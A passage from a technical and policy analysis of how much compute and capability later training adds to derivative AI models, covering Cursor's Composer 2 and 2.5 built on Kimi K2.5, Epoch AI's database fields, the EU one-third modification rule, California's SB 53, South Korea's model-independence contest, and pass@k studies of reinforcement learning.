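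Fewer tokens would be needed if the attempts were long. If every token took about six times as much compute as the simple rule suggests, as *Kimi K2*'s figures imply for a length of 128,000 tokens, reinforcement learning on about 12 trillion tokens would be enough. That is roughly 120 million work sessions of 100,000 tokens each. Cursor writes that each of its clusters can start more than 500 coding environments a second, so a single cluster could start 120 million in under three days, although running them would take much longer.

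Cursor could plausibly also have rented the hardware. Assuming one processor sustains roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on average, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5 million processor-hours. That is about 5,000 processors running for the roughly six weeks between the date on Moonshot's report and Composer 2's launch, which a company the size of Cursor could probably afford, since VentureBeat puts its valuation at $29.3 billion. The assumed speed is optimistic for a run in which much of the work is generation, so the run might have needed several times as many processors.

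So the claim is possible, but it requires a very large run in a short time. A smaller run could have produced the same fraction if Cursor measured compute in processor-hours or money, or left K2's pretraining out of B. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without token counts or hardware records. Cursor also has an interest in reporting a high fraction, since its valuation depends partly on whether customers and investors see it as a company that trains models.

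The description "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" would still be inaccurate even if Cursor had overstated M by a factor of five relative to the whole lineage. M/B would then be 0.6, which is proportionally more added training than Llemma had.

### Composer 2.5's 85%

Cursor reported a higher figure for Composer 2.5. Its product page says that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL", which gives M/B ≈ 5.7 if "its compute" means all the compute used to train the model, including Moonshot's. That is the natural reading, because the sentence contrasts the added training with an open base. But *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, in The Decoder, describes the figure as 85% of the "compute budget", which could mean only Cursor's own spending. That would exclude Moonshot's compute, so the figure could not be used to estimate M/B.

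On the natural reading, and with the same definition of B, Cursor added about 1.9 times as much compute to Composer 2.5 as to Composer 2. Cursor also says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it trained the new model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The two figures don't conflict, since synthetic tasks were only part of the training and a task can take a few thousand tokens or several hundred thousand. But they show why an assessor shouldn't use task counts as a substitute for compute.

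The launch post says that Composer 2.5 is built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, which would be true whether Cursor started again from that checkpoint or continued from Composer 2. In the first case, all of M was new training. In the second, more than half of M had already gone into Composer 2, and the new training was about 2.7 times B. The ratio to Kimi K2.5 is the same either way, but a forecaster adding up Cursor's training for the year would get 8.7 times B in the first case and 5.7 times B in the second.

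Cursor hasn't disclosed enough to check any of this. Fact sheets in the style of *The Batch* can still help by recording what is missing. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, for example, lists Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. An assessor should therefore record 75% and 85% as the developer's own figures, next to an independent estimate of B, and leave M as a range.

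### A much lighter fine-tune

Nous Research, which fine-tunes open-weight models, made Arete-27B with about 52.8 million tokens. If all 27 billion weights were active for every token, the added compute was

M = 6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (52.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

One processor sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second could do this in under two and a half hours, compared with the 5 million hours estimated above for Composer 2.

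The ratio M/B depends on how long the parent trained, but it is small for any realistic length. It would be about 0.00005 if the parent trained on 1 trillion tokens and about 0.0000035 if it trained on 15 trillion. Counting the tokens as reinforcement learning at 8N instead of 6N would raise both figures by a third, but they would still be small.

Arete-27B and Composer 2 are both fine-tunes in the broad sense, but their ratios differ by a factor of at least 50,000 if Cursor's claim is right. The term "fine-tune" is therefore almost useless for judging how much work went into a model.

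### What Epoch AI's database records

Anyone comparing many models will probably use Epoch AI's database, which has fields for the parent model and for fine-tuning compute. The fields differ in how they account for the parent, so their definitions need careful reading.

The training compute field holds the total for a model, pretraining plus fine-tuning, so for a derivative it should equal B + M. The training time field includes every phase of the developer's own work but excludes time spent on a previously published parent. Each rule is sensible by itself, because compute is meant to cover everything behind the model and time is meant to show how long the developer's project took.

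Combining the two fields can produce absurd results. Suppose a company fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 for ten hours. The entry would show about 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute and ten hours of training. Dividing the compute by the time gives 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take about 170,000 processors at the speed assumed earlier, though the company might have used only eight.

Epoch AI uses the developer's own compute figure where there is one, and otherwise estimates compute from processor-hours or from the updates made to the weights. An estimate based only on weight updates would miss the compute used for generation during reinforcement learning (the 2NG term in the formula above), so two derivative models with similar training could have noticeably different compute entries.

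Many entries lack the information needed to calculate M/B:

| Field | Entries filled in, out of 3,731 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Base model (the parent) | 709 | 19% |
| Fine-tuning compute | 260 | 7% |

Even if all 260 entries with fine-tuning compute also name a parent, another 449 name a parent without giving the added compute. Epoch AI fills in both fields only "if applicable", so an empty parent field may mean that the developer trained the model from scratch, or that nobody has established what it came from. We therefore can't assume that the 81% of entries with no named parent are all original models.

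Where total compute C and fine-tuning compute F are both available, the ratio is F/(C − F). The assessor still has to check whose training F describes, because a laboratory can fine-tune a base model it pretrained itself, and the ratio would then compare two stages of one company's work. Subtracting a parent's total from a derivative's to find the added compute M works only when M is large. Arete-27B's 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, for example, would be lost in the rounding of almost any modern parent's total.

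### How a light fine-tune could join the frontier

Epoch AI also marks some entries as frontier models. In June 2026, its overview defined these as models in the top 10 by training compute when released. Its list of fields uses the top 5 instead and marks 138 entries as frontier models. The top 5 appears to be the current rule, because the list of fields covers 3,731 models, up from the 3,545 that Epoch AI counted on 13 June 2026. Anyone using the label should check which rule applied to their copy of the data.

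Both rules rank models by total compute, so a derivative can rank high because of the compute used to train its parent. Suppose the five largest training runs used 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer of the second model published its weights. A small company fine-tunes that model with 10²¹ FLOP, 1/400,000 of the parent's compute. The new model's total is 4.00001 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the parent's, so it ranks second.

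The list then contains the same pretraining run twice. If another laboratory later trains a model from scratch with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that model misses the top 5 only because the fine-tune is counted. A chart of frontier developers would include the small company and leave out the laboratory that did one of the five largest runs.

Epoch AI's staff can prevent this by deciding which models to include, and most light fine-tunes would attract little attention anyway. Among related versions, they give priority to the one that used the most compute. That works well for a family of different sizes, but between a parent and its fine-tune it would favour the fine-tune, whose total is always at least slightly higher. They can also add a version that is notable in its own right, for example because it set a record on a recognised benchmark. A derivative of a very large model could qualify this way even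 if it took little extra compute to train.

The same problem affects any fixed threshold. Epoch AI keeps a separate list of large-scale models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, and every derivative of Kimi K2.5 passes that threshold through inherited compute alone. A count of the companies on such a list would include some that have never run a large training job.

To rank training runs, an assessor should count only the compute used in each run, and keep the total that includes the inherited model for charts comparing capability with compute. The imaginary fine-tune then drops from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²¹ and leaves the frontier list. Composer 2 would still rank high if Cursor's figures are right, because even the lower estimate of its added training, 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is about three times the compute Moonshot used to turn K2 into K2.5, leaving aside post-training.

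## Official rules for what counts as a new model

Regulators also need to distinguish new models from adapted ones, because their rules put duties on a model's developer. The European Commission compares the compute a company added with the compute used to train the original model, while California adds the two together. In South Korea, a government contest required teams to design and pretrain their models domestically, so starting from an existing model's weights could disqualify an entry, no matter how much training followed.

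### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. It places most of its duties on the "provider", the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act recognises that someone else may create a new model by modifying an existing one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when this happens.

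The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, it uses added compute of more than a third of the original model's training compute. With M for added and B for inherited compute, as before, the condition is

M > B/3

At the threshold, total compute is B + B/3 = 4B/3, and the modifier's share is (B/3) / (4B/3) = 1/4. A company therefore becomes a provider once it has supplied more than a quarter of all the compute used to make the modified model.

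Nous Research's Arete-27B falls far short of the threshold. If its parent trained on 1 trillion tokens, the parent's training compute, B, is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and the threshold is 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. Nous added about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it would have needed more than 6,000 times as much training compute to become a provider. If the parent trained on more tokens, the threshold would be higher.

If Cursor's figures are right, Composer 2 is well above the one-third threshold. The claimed ratio of about 3 is nine times the threshold. A third of the estimated 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 is about 2.0 × 10²⁴, and even the lower estimate of Cursor's training, 9.2 × 10²⁴, is 4.5 times that. Kimi K2.5's undisclosed post-training would raise the threshold, but it would have to be very large to change the result.

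Cursor could still argue that a programming model isn't general-purpose. The Commission treats code as text, and normally considers a text-generating model general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP. But it makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks competently, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Composer 2 reads instructions, plans work and writes many kinds of software, so the exception doesn't seem to apply.

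A modifier that counts as a provider needs to cover only the modification in its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says companies that modify a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

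### When the original compute is unknown

Some developers don't disclose how much compute they used. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the parent counts as a model with systemic risk, a legal category for the most advanced models. For any other general-purpose parent, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²).

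These substitutes can be far stricter than the rule they replace. The first and last parents in the table are invented.

| Parent | Actual compute (FLOP) | One-third of actual | Substitute threshold | Substitute as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose model | 2 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² | 17% |
| Kimi K2.5, if not classed as a systemic risk | 6.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | 0.5% |
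| Very large model with systemic risk | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |

A company that used 10²³ FLOP to modify Kimi K2.5 would be a provider under the substitute threshold, but would have used only a twentieth of the compute needed to reach the ordinary one. It therefore has good reason to estimate the parent model's training compute, which is fairly easy to do from Moonshot's published token counts. Forecasters shouldn't treat crossing a fixed threshold as evidence of a large contribution, because the same amount of added training can be substantial for one parent model and negligible for another.

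### Which operations count

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, it counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, and when deciding whether a model belongs in that category, it uses a cumulative total, which should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

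Compute used to generate synthetic data therefore counts in the broader total, unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes compute for discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100.

The difference can be large. If a model trains on the best tenth of the text it writes, each training token takes about 20N operations to generate and 6N to learn from. The broader total is then more than four times the compute used for the weight updates.

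Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The narrower definition clearly covers the passes in which the model learns from its attempts, but the Commission doesn't state whether generating those attempts "directly" contributes to the updates. If generation doesn't count, the compute counted for reinforcement learning in which the developer trains on every generated token drops from about 8N to 6N operations per token. That would reduce Composer 2's claimed ratio from 3 to 2.25 at the lowest, assuming B stayed the same, so Cursor would remain a provider.

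Several exclusions match the earlier treatment of M and B. Developers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and research that improved the model only through what their staff learned. They can also leave out the compute used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, or a teacher model used in distillation. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so Cursor's 4-bit operations would count in full.

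The broader total explicitly includes the compute used to train inherited weights. Based on published token counts, Composer 2's parent, Kimi K2.5, used about 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Adding the training Cursor claims to have done brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.4 × 10²⁵, so Composer 2 would cross the threshold even though its parent might not. Cursor could then dispute the presumption by showing that its model did not match the most advanced ones, but this would be difficult to argue because it advertised "frontier-level" coding.

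The Commission accepts estimates that, in the provider's best judgement, are within 30% of the true figure. If M and B are both off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.86 times the estimate. When the estimated ratio is between about 0.18 and 0.62, the true ratio could therefore be above or below one-third. Composer 2 and Arete-27B are far outside that range, but a moderately heavy derivative might not be.

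### Why a developer's own updates remain the same model

Only downstream actors can create a new model by crossing the one-third threshold, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. For the original provider, a model begins with its large pretraining run, and all later development by that provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model.

The Commission says it defines a model broadly because developers repeatedly fine-tune, merge, compress and distil their models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The broad definition also keeps duties in force after release. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing its dangers and can't treat each update as a separate product with its own history.

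The same training can have a different legal result depending on who does it. Moonshot turned Kimi K2 into Kimi K2.5 with roughly as much compute as it had spent on K2's pretraining. If another company had done this, its ratio of new compute to original compute would have been about 1, three times the threshold, and it would have become a provider. Because Moonshot did the work itself, K2.5 appears to count as a later stage of K2.

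The Commission describes the large pretraining run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities, and Moonshot calls its training on an additional 15 trillion tokens pretraining. A second run of this size could arguably begin a new model, although the guidelines treat everything after the first run as further development.

Whether OpenAI's models count as new under the Commission's approach would depend on how their base models were trained, which is disputed. If GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 share one pretraining run, they count as the same model, despite the large difference in what they can do. If OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5 from scratch, it counts as a new model.

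Many companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service without giving them the weights. The Commission says that when a developer and a modifier work together, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, but that the answer depends on the individual case.

### Weaknesses of a relative threshold

The Commission prefers a relative threshold because training a larger model on a given amount of data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would therefore catch a modification of a large model sooner than the same modification of a small one. With a relative threshold, the original model's size cancels out, provided the modifier updates every weight.

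But the ratio still depends on how long the parent was trained. Two examples in the guidelines show this, although the Commission uses them for another purpose. One model has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the other has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion. If a modifier trained either model on another 5 trillion tokens, the ratio would be 0.14 for the first and 0.42 for the second, so only the second modification would cross the threshold. The smaller model also has the higher threshold in absolute terms, about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP compared with 6 × 10²².

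Chains of derivatives create another difficulty because the guidelines don't explain whether "the original model" means the first model in the chain or the one each company received. Suppose five companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the compute accumulated so far. The final total is 1.3⁵, or 3.7, times the original, and 73% of it came from the modifiers. But if each company compares its added compute with that of the model it received, none of them crosses the one-third threshold.

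The more basic objection is that compute may be the wrong thing to measure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that some changes can substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks without much computing power. A short fine-tune that removes a model's refusals is one example. The Commission can in principle respond to such cases, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, but companies are likely to rely on the figure because it is the part they can calculate.

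### What changed in 2026

The one-third rule appears unchanged so far in 2026. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave the publication date as 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two other dates for the guidelines, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026, but its description matches the 2025 text. It mentions no new test for modified models, either in the guidelines or among the amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026.

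The Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since 2 August 2026. It can enforce the Act based on its own interpretation, but the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes later official answers, under which duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control. According to CADE, the Commission's AI Office expects to keep relying on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

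The separate 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk is more likely to change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. It also reported that experts and EU governments had urged one, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

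Raising the threshold would also affect companies that modify existing models. When the training compute of a parent model with systemic risk is undisclosed, the rules substitute a third of the threshold at the time. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would raise this substitute to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and some companies would no longer count as providers even though their models hadn't changed.

### Adding up the compute in American state laws

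California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier model safety, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The law sets no minimum ratio of later compute to original compute, so a developer can't keep a model below the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

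Composer 2 would not qualify, because its estimated total of 1.5 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is between a seventh and a quarter of the legal threshold. GPT-5 set a capability record when it came out, but it would also fall short on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An assessor who relied on the legal definition to identify frontier models would therefore have missed a leading one.

As with Epoch AI's frontier list, a light fine-tune of a very large model could exceed the threshold because its parent's compute is included. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet that threshold in training the model. The natural reading is that the company that did the fine-tuning would not become a frontier developer, even if its model counts as a frontier model. The reference to modifications of a "preceding" model leaves some room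 for argument about whose compute counts toward the developer's total.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish certain information when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law sets no compute ratio for "substantially", so a short period of training could trigger this requirement if it changed the model enough.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois's SB 315 also take a cumulative approach. Anyone applying either law should check its current definitions rather than assume that California's result carries over. For example, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 had a test based partly on the cost of compute and a separate route for distilled models. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

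### South Korea's contest for home-made models

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT cared about lineage because it wanted the country to be able to develop advanced models without depending on foreign ones. In 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage, to compete for public support, including access to processors. The ministry planned to eliminate some of the teams over successive evaluations.

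Teams had to design and pretrain their models themselves. They could draw on published research and open-source code, as almost every developer does. Just before the first decision, a public argument began over what this allowed in practice.

On 1 January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The main evidence was a very high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale the signals passing through each layer and make up a tiny fraction of a language model. The accuser also pointed to similarities in the code, including a reference to Zhipu.

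The similarity was much weaker evidence than it looked. Developers usually set normalisation weights to 1 before training, and most remain positive. Two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction even if they have nothing to do with each other. If the weights in each list have mean μ and standard deviation σ and vary independently, their expected cosine similarity is approximately

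μ² / (μ² + σ²)

This gives 0.99 when σ is a tenth of μ and 0.96 when σ is a fifth of μ. Subtracting each list's mean before comparing them removes the shared direction, and the expected similarity falls to about zero. Critics of the accusation made this point and found similarly high values for models with no known connection. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid this mistake.

Upstage answered on 2 January by showing its training records and checkpoints at a public session. Such records are good evidence because a model with random weights starts by giving every token about the same probability. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, its average loss is about ln 200,000, or 12.2. A model that begins with another model's weights and tokenizer normally starts with a far lower loss. A company could fake a graph of the loss, but a series of checkpoints that outsiders can run and compare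 would be much harder to fake.

The accuser apologised the next day and acknowledged that the similarity of the normalisation weights was not enough to support the claim. The episode was over in three days because Upstage had kept its records and was willing to show them. The dispute over Huawei's Pangu never had a comparable public examination.

Attention then turned to Naver, whose entry used the weights of an image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family. Naver acknowledged this but argued that it had developed the core language model itself and that the encoder was replaceable.

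The ministry did not accept this, and on 15 January it eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement. It also eliminated NC AI for its overall results. It explained that teams could use open-source designs, but for a model to count as independent, they had to at least reset the weights and train them anew. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and Motif Technologies, a Korean start-up, later took an additional place.

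Critics had also questioned SK Telecom because some of the code for running its A.X K1 model resembled code from DeepSeek. The company replied that this code only runs the finished model and that it had trained the weights from scratch. Under the ministry's condition, similar code doesn't disqualify a model whose weights are new.

Naver's case shows that whether a model counts as new can depend on how a rule treats borrowed components. Qwen's image encoders of that generation have about 0.7 billion parameters, roughly 2% of a 32-billion-parameter model like Naver's, so such a model would also fail the 1% limit in the forecasting question proposed earlier. The ministry's condition has no such allowance and, applied literally, could exclude even Kimi K2.5, whose borrowed encoder is well within that limit.

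The ministry planned another evaluation for August 2026, so its January decision is evidence of how it understood independence then, but may not set the standard for the rest of the contest.

### Choosing a rule for frontier progress

The table applies the rules to cases already discussed, as if each one fell within the relevant jurisdiction and the developers' figures were right.

| Model | EU guidelines | SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold | Korean requirement |
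|---|---|---|---|
| Arete-27B | Nous does not become a provider | Below | Fails |
| Composer 2 | Cursor becomes a provider | Below | Fails |
| Kimi K2.5 | Probably the same model as K2 | Below, unless post-training was enormous | Doubtful because of the image encoder |
| GPT-5, if it uses GPT-4o's base | Same model as GPT-4o | Below, on Epoch AI's estimate | Passes |

The Korean requirement is the best starting point for judging which organisations can produce a competitive base model. It tests whether the organisation did the pretraining, which can't be replaced by adding a large amount of compute to an existing model. An assessor should drop the national element and allow small borrowed components, since replacing Naver's image encoder would show little about whether Naver can pretrain a language model.

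The EU groups a developer's own updates by pretraining run, an approach that is also useful for counting base models. That count must exclude the EU's one-third rule, which would make Composer 2 a new model from a new provider but not Kimi K2.5, even though both were made by giving an existing model a great deal of further training.

The ratio behind the one-third rule works better as a description of effort than as a cutoff, because an assessor can report it without deciding when a fine-tune becomes a new model. A cumulative total like California's suits charts of capability against compute.

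None of these rules can identify the most capable model or the source of the latest gain. OpenAI's reasoning models set records but may not count as new models under the Commission's definition, and a company could cross the one-third threshold with months of training that didn't improve its model.

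## Measuring how much capability the later training added

An assessor has to test the parent and the derivative on the same tasks to measure what the added training achieved, because the amount of training doesn't show this.

### A fair comparison

The parent model and its derivative should have the same tools, limit on thinking and number of attempts, and the tests should cover several fields. The gain on each test is the derivative's score minus the parent's. Several things other than better training can produce or hide a gain.

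The parent model may have been tested with a weak prompt. A base model can often work out an answer but fail to present it in the form the grader expects, so developers usually show it a few solved examples first. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt outscored the 175-billion-parameter version without them. An assessor who tests the parent without examples may credit the later training with a gain that a better prompt would have produced.

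The derivative may also use more computation to answer. Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to reason at length, and the parent might close part of the gap in scores if it were allowed to write as much or to try several times. Capping both models at the same number of tokens removes this advantage, but it can penalise a derivative that has learned to use long reasoning well. Reporting scores at several token limits is therefore better.

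The gain will look too large if test questions leaked into the derivative's new training data, and may look too small if they leaked into the parent's data, because the parent's score will be too high. Leakage is common enough that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, after finding that frontier models could reproduce its reference solutions from memory.

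Training that improves a model in one field may weaken it in others. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning had the least effect on general ability, while supervised fine-tuning usually reduced it. A derivative that has had both kinds of training therefore needs tests outside its speciality.

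Finally, the "parent" may already have had a lot of post-training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from Nvidia, describes long reinforcement learning on a small model that raised average single-attempt scores by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had made by training a Qwen model on the written reasoning of its R1 model. Nvidia was right to measure its gains from that starting model, because a comparison with Qwen's original would also have credited Nvidia with DeepSeek's work.

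### Composer 2 beside Kimi K2.5

Cursor published scores for Composer 2 and its parent, Kimi K2.5, on three programming benchmarks. CursorBench uses tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix reported problems in public software projects, and Terminal-Bench tests whether it can complete tasks on the command line. Cursor ran both models in its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. It also listed the scores Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5.

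| | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| **Gain** | **25.3** | **8.6** | **14.4** |
| Kimi K2.5 as reported by Moonshot | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| **Gain** | – | **0.7** | **10.9** |

Using one harness gives both models the same tools, but Composer 2 was trained with those tools throughout its reinforcement learning and Kimi K2.5 was not. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's tests, which accounts for nearly all of Composer 2's 8.6-point gain. However, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 scored higher on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness than in its developer's own tests, so the harness doesn't lower every outside model's scores. Moonshot may also have chosen favourable settings for its tests. The gain in general ability at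 this kind of repair work is probably between 0.7 and 8.6 points, and Cursor describes the two models' performance on this benchmark as similar.

The gain on Terminal-Bench holds up much better, at 10.9 points even against Moonshot's figure.

CursorBench shows the largest gain but is also the test closest to Composer 2's training. In Cursor's harness, the company's older model Composer 1.5 scores within a point of Kimi K2.5 on both public benchmarks but 8.2 points higher on CursorBench. This suggests that about a third of the 25.3-point gain could come from training for Cursor's particular kind of work.

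This advantage may still reflect a useful skill. The typical CursorBench task has a 390-character description and needs changes to 181 lines of code, whereas the public programming tests that Cursor compared it with have much longer descriptions and need changes to only 7 to 10 lines. A model that does well on CursorBench has to work out what a terse request means. Cursor keeps the tasks private, which helps prevent leakage but also stops outsiders from rerunning the test.

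The scores measure the combined effect of all the training Cursor did for Composer 2: continued pretraining, a short stage of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Cursor's training curves show performance on CursorBench tasks rising throughout the reinforcement learning, so that stage helped. But the curves start from a checkpoint that Cursor had already trained further, so they don't show how much of the 25.3 points came from reinforcement learning.

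The comparison also doesn't show what Moonshot's base model could do, because Kimi K2.5 had already been through Moonshot's post-training. Cursor doesn't state the thinking limit for Kimi K2.5 alongside the model's scores. All three benchmarks test programming, the only ability Cursor was trying to improve. The results support the claim that Composer 2 is better at programming than Kimi K2.5, at least inside Cursor's editor, but they don't show whether it became worse at mathematics, writing or interpreting images.

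### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability

If later training raises a model's score from 30% to 60%, the model may have learned to solve new problems. It may also have become more reliable at problems the parent model could already solve occasionally. In that case, the training elicited, or brought out, an ability the parent already had. The difference affects who deserves credit for the gain. It also matters to forecasters, because it may take few resources for someone else to elicit an ability that a parent model already has.

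Researchers try to separate the two possibilities by giving each model many attempts. The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The tester doesn't know p, so the usual method is to run n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

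where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 out of 10 attempts are correct and k is 3, then pass@3 = 1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.53. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k. Suppose a parent solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
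|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10% | 99.9% |
| Derivative | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared parent models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions further trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the parent models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter parent solved about 9% more of the problems than its derivative when each had 128 attempts per problem.

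Lucky guesses could explain such a result, because a model that attempts a mathematics problem 128 times may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the parent and the derivative had each solved 25 of these. At least one answer contained correct reasoning for 24 of the problems the parent solved and 23 of those the derivative solved. The parent also gave high probability to the derivative's answers, which suggests that training had mostly made existing lines of reasoning more common.

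In the mathematics tests, the parent models' prompts included no solved examples. This probably lowered their single-attempt scores and made the effect of training look larger at k = 1, but it can't explain why the parent models scored higher than the trained models at large k. In the programming and image tests, the parent models had already had instruction tuning or distillation, so those results don't show how reinforcement learning affects a bare base model.

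A higher pass@128 is mainly useful to someone who can tell which of the 128 answers is right, such as a programmer with a good set of automatic tests. Most users see one answer and would be better off with the fine-tuned model.

### Newer evidence on both sides

Nvidia researchers working on ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, argued that the reinforcement learning in these experiments was too short. The gains in *Scaling Up RL*, which used about 16,000 processor-hours, show that small models can keep improving for a long time. But those gains are in single-attempt scores, which rise whether a model learns to solve new problems or just becomes more reliable.

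Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with problems that a model never solves. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by finding problems at the edge of a model's ability and training it on a teacher's solutions to a few of them, about 20 in each of three rounds, before reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points with this method and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. This shows that post-training can extend what a model solves, although some of the new ability may have come from the teacher.

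Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1, so more training on it can barely raise the score. That training still makes the model's answers less varied, which can make it lose rare successes on other problems. In one of their runs, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

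Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the parent had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, even as the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. This is evidence of new ability, but 256 failures don't prove that the parent couldn't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

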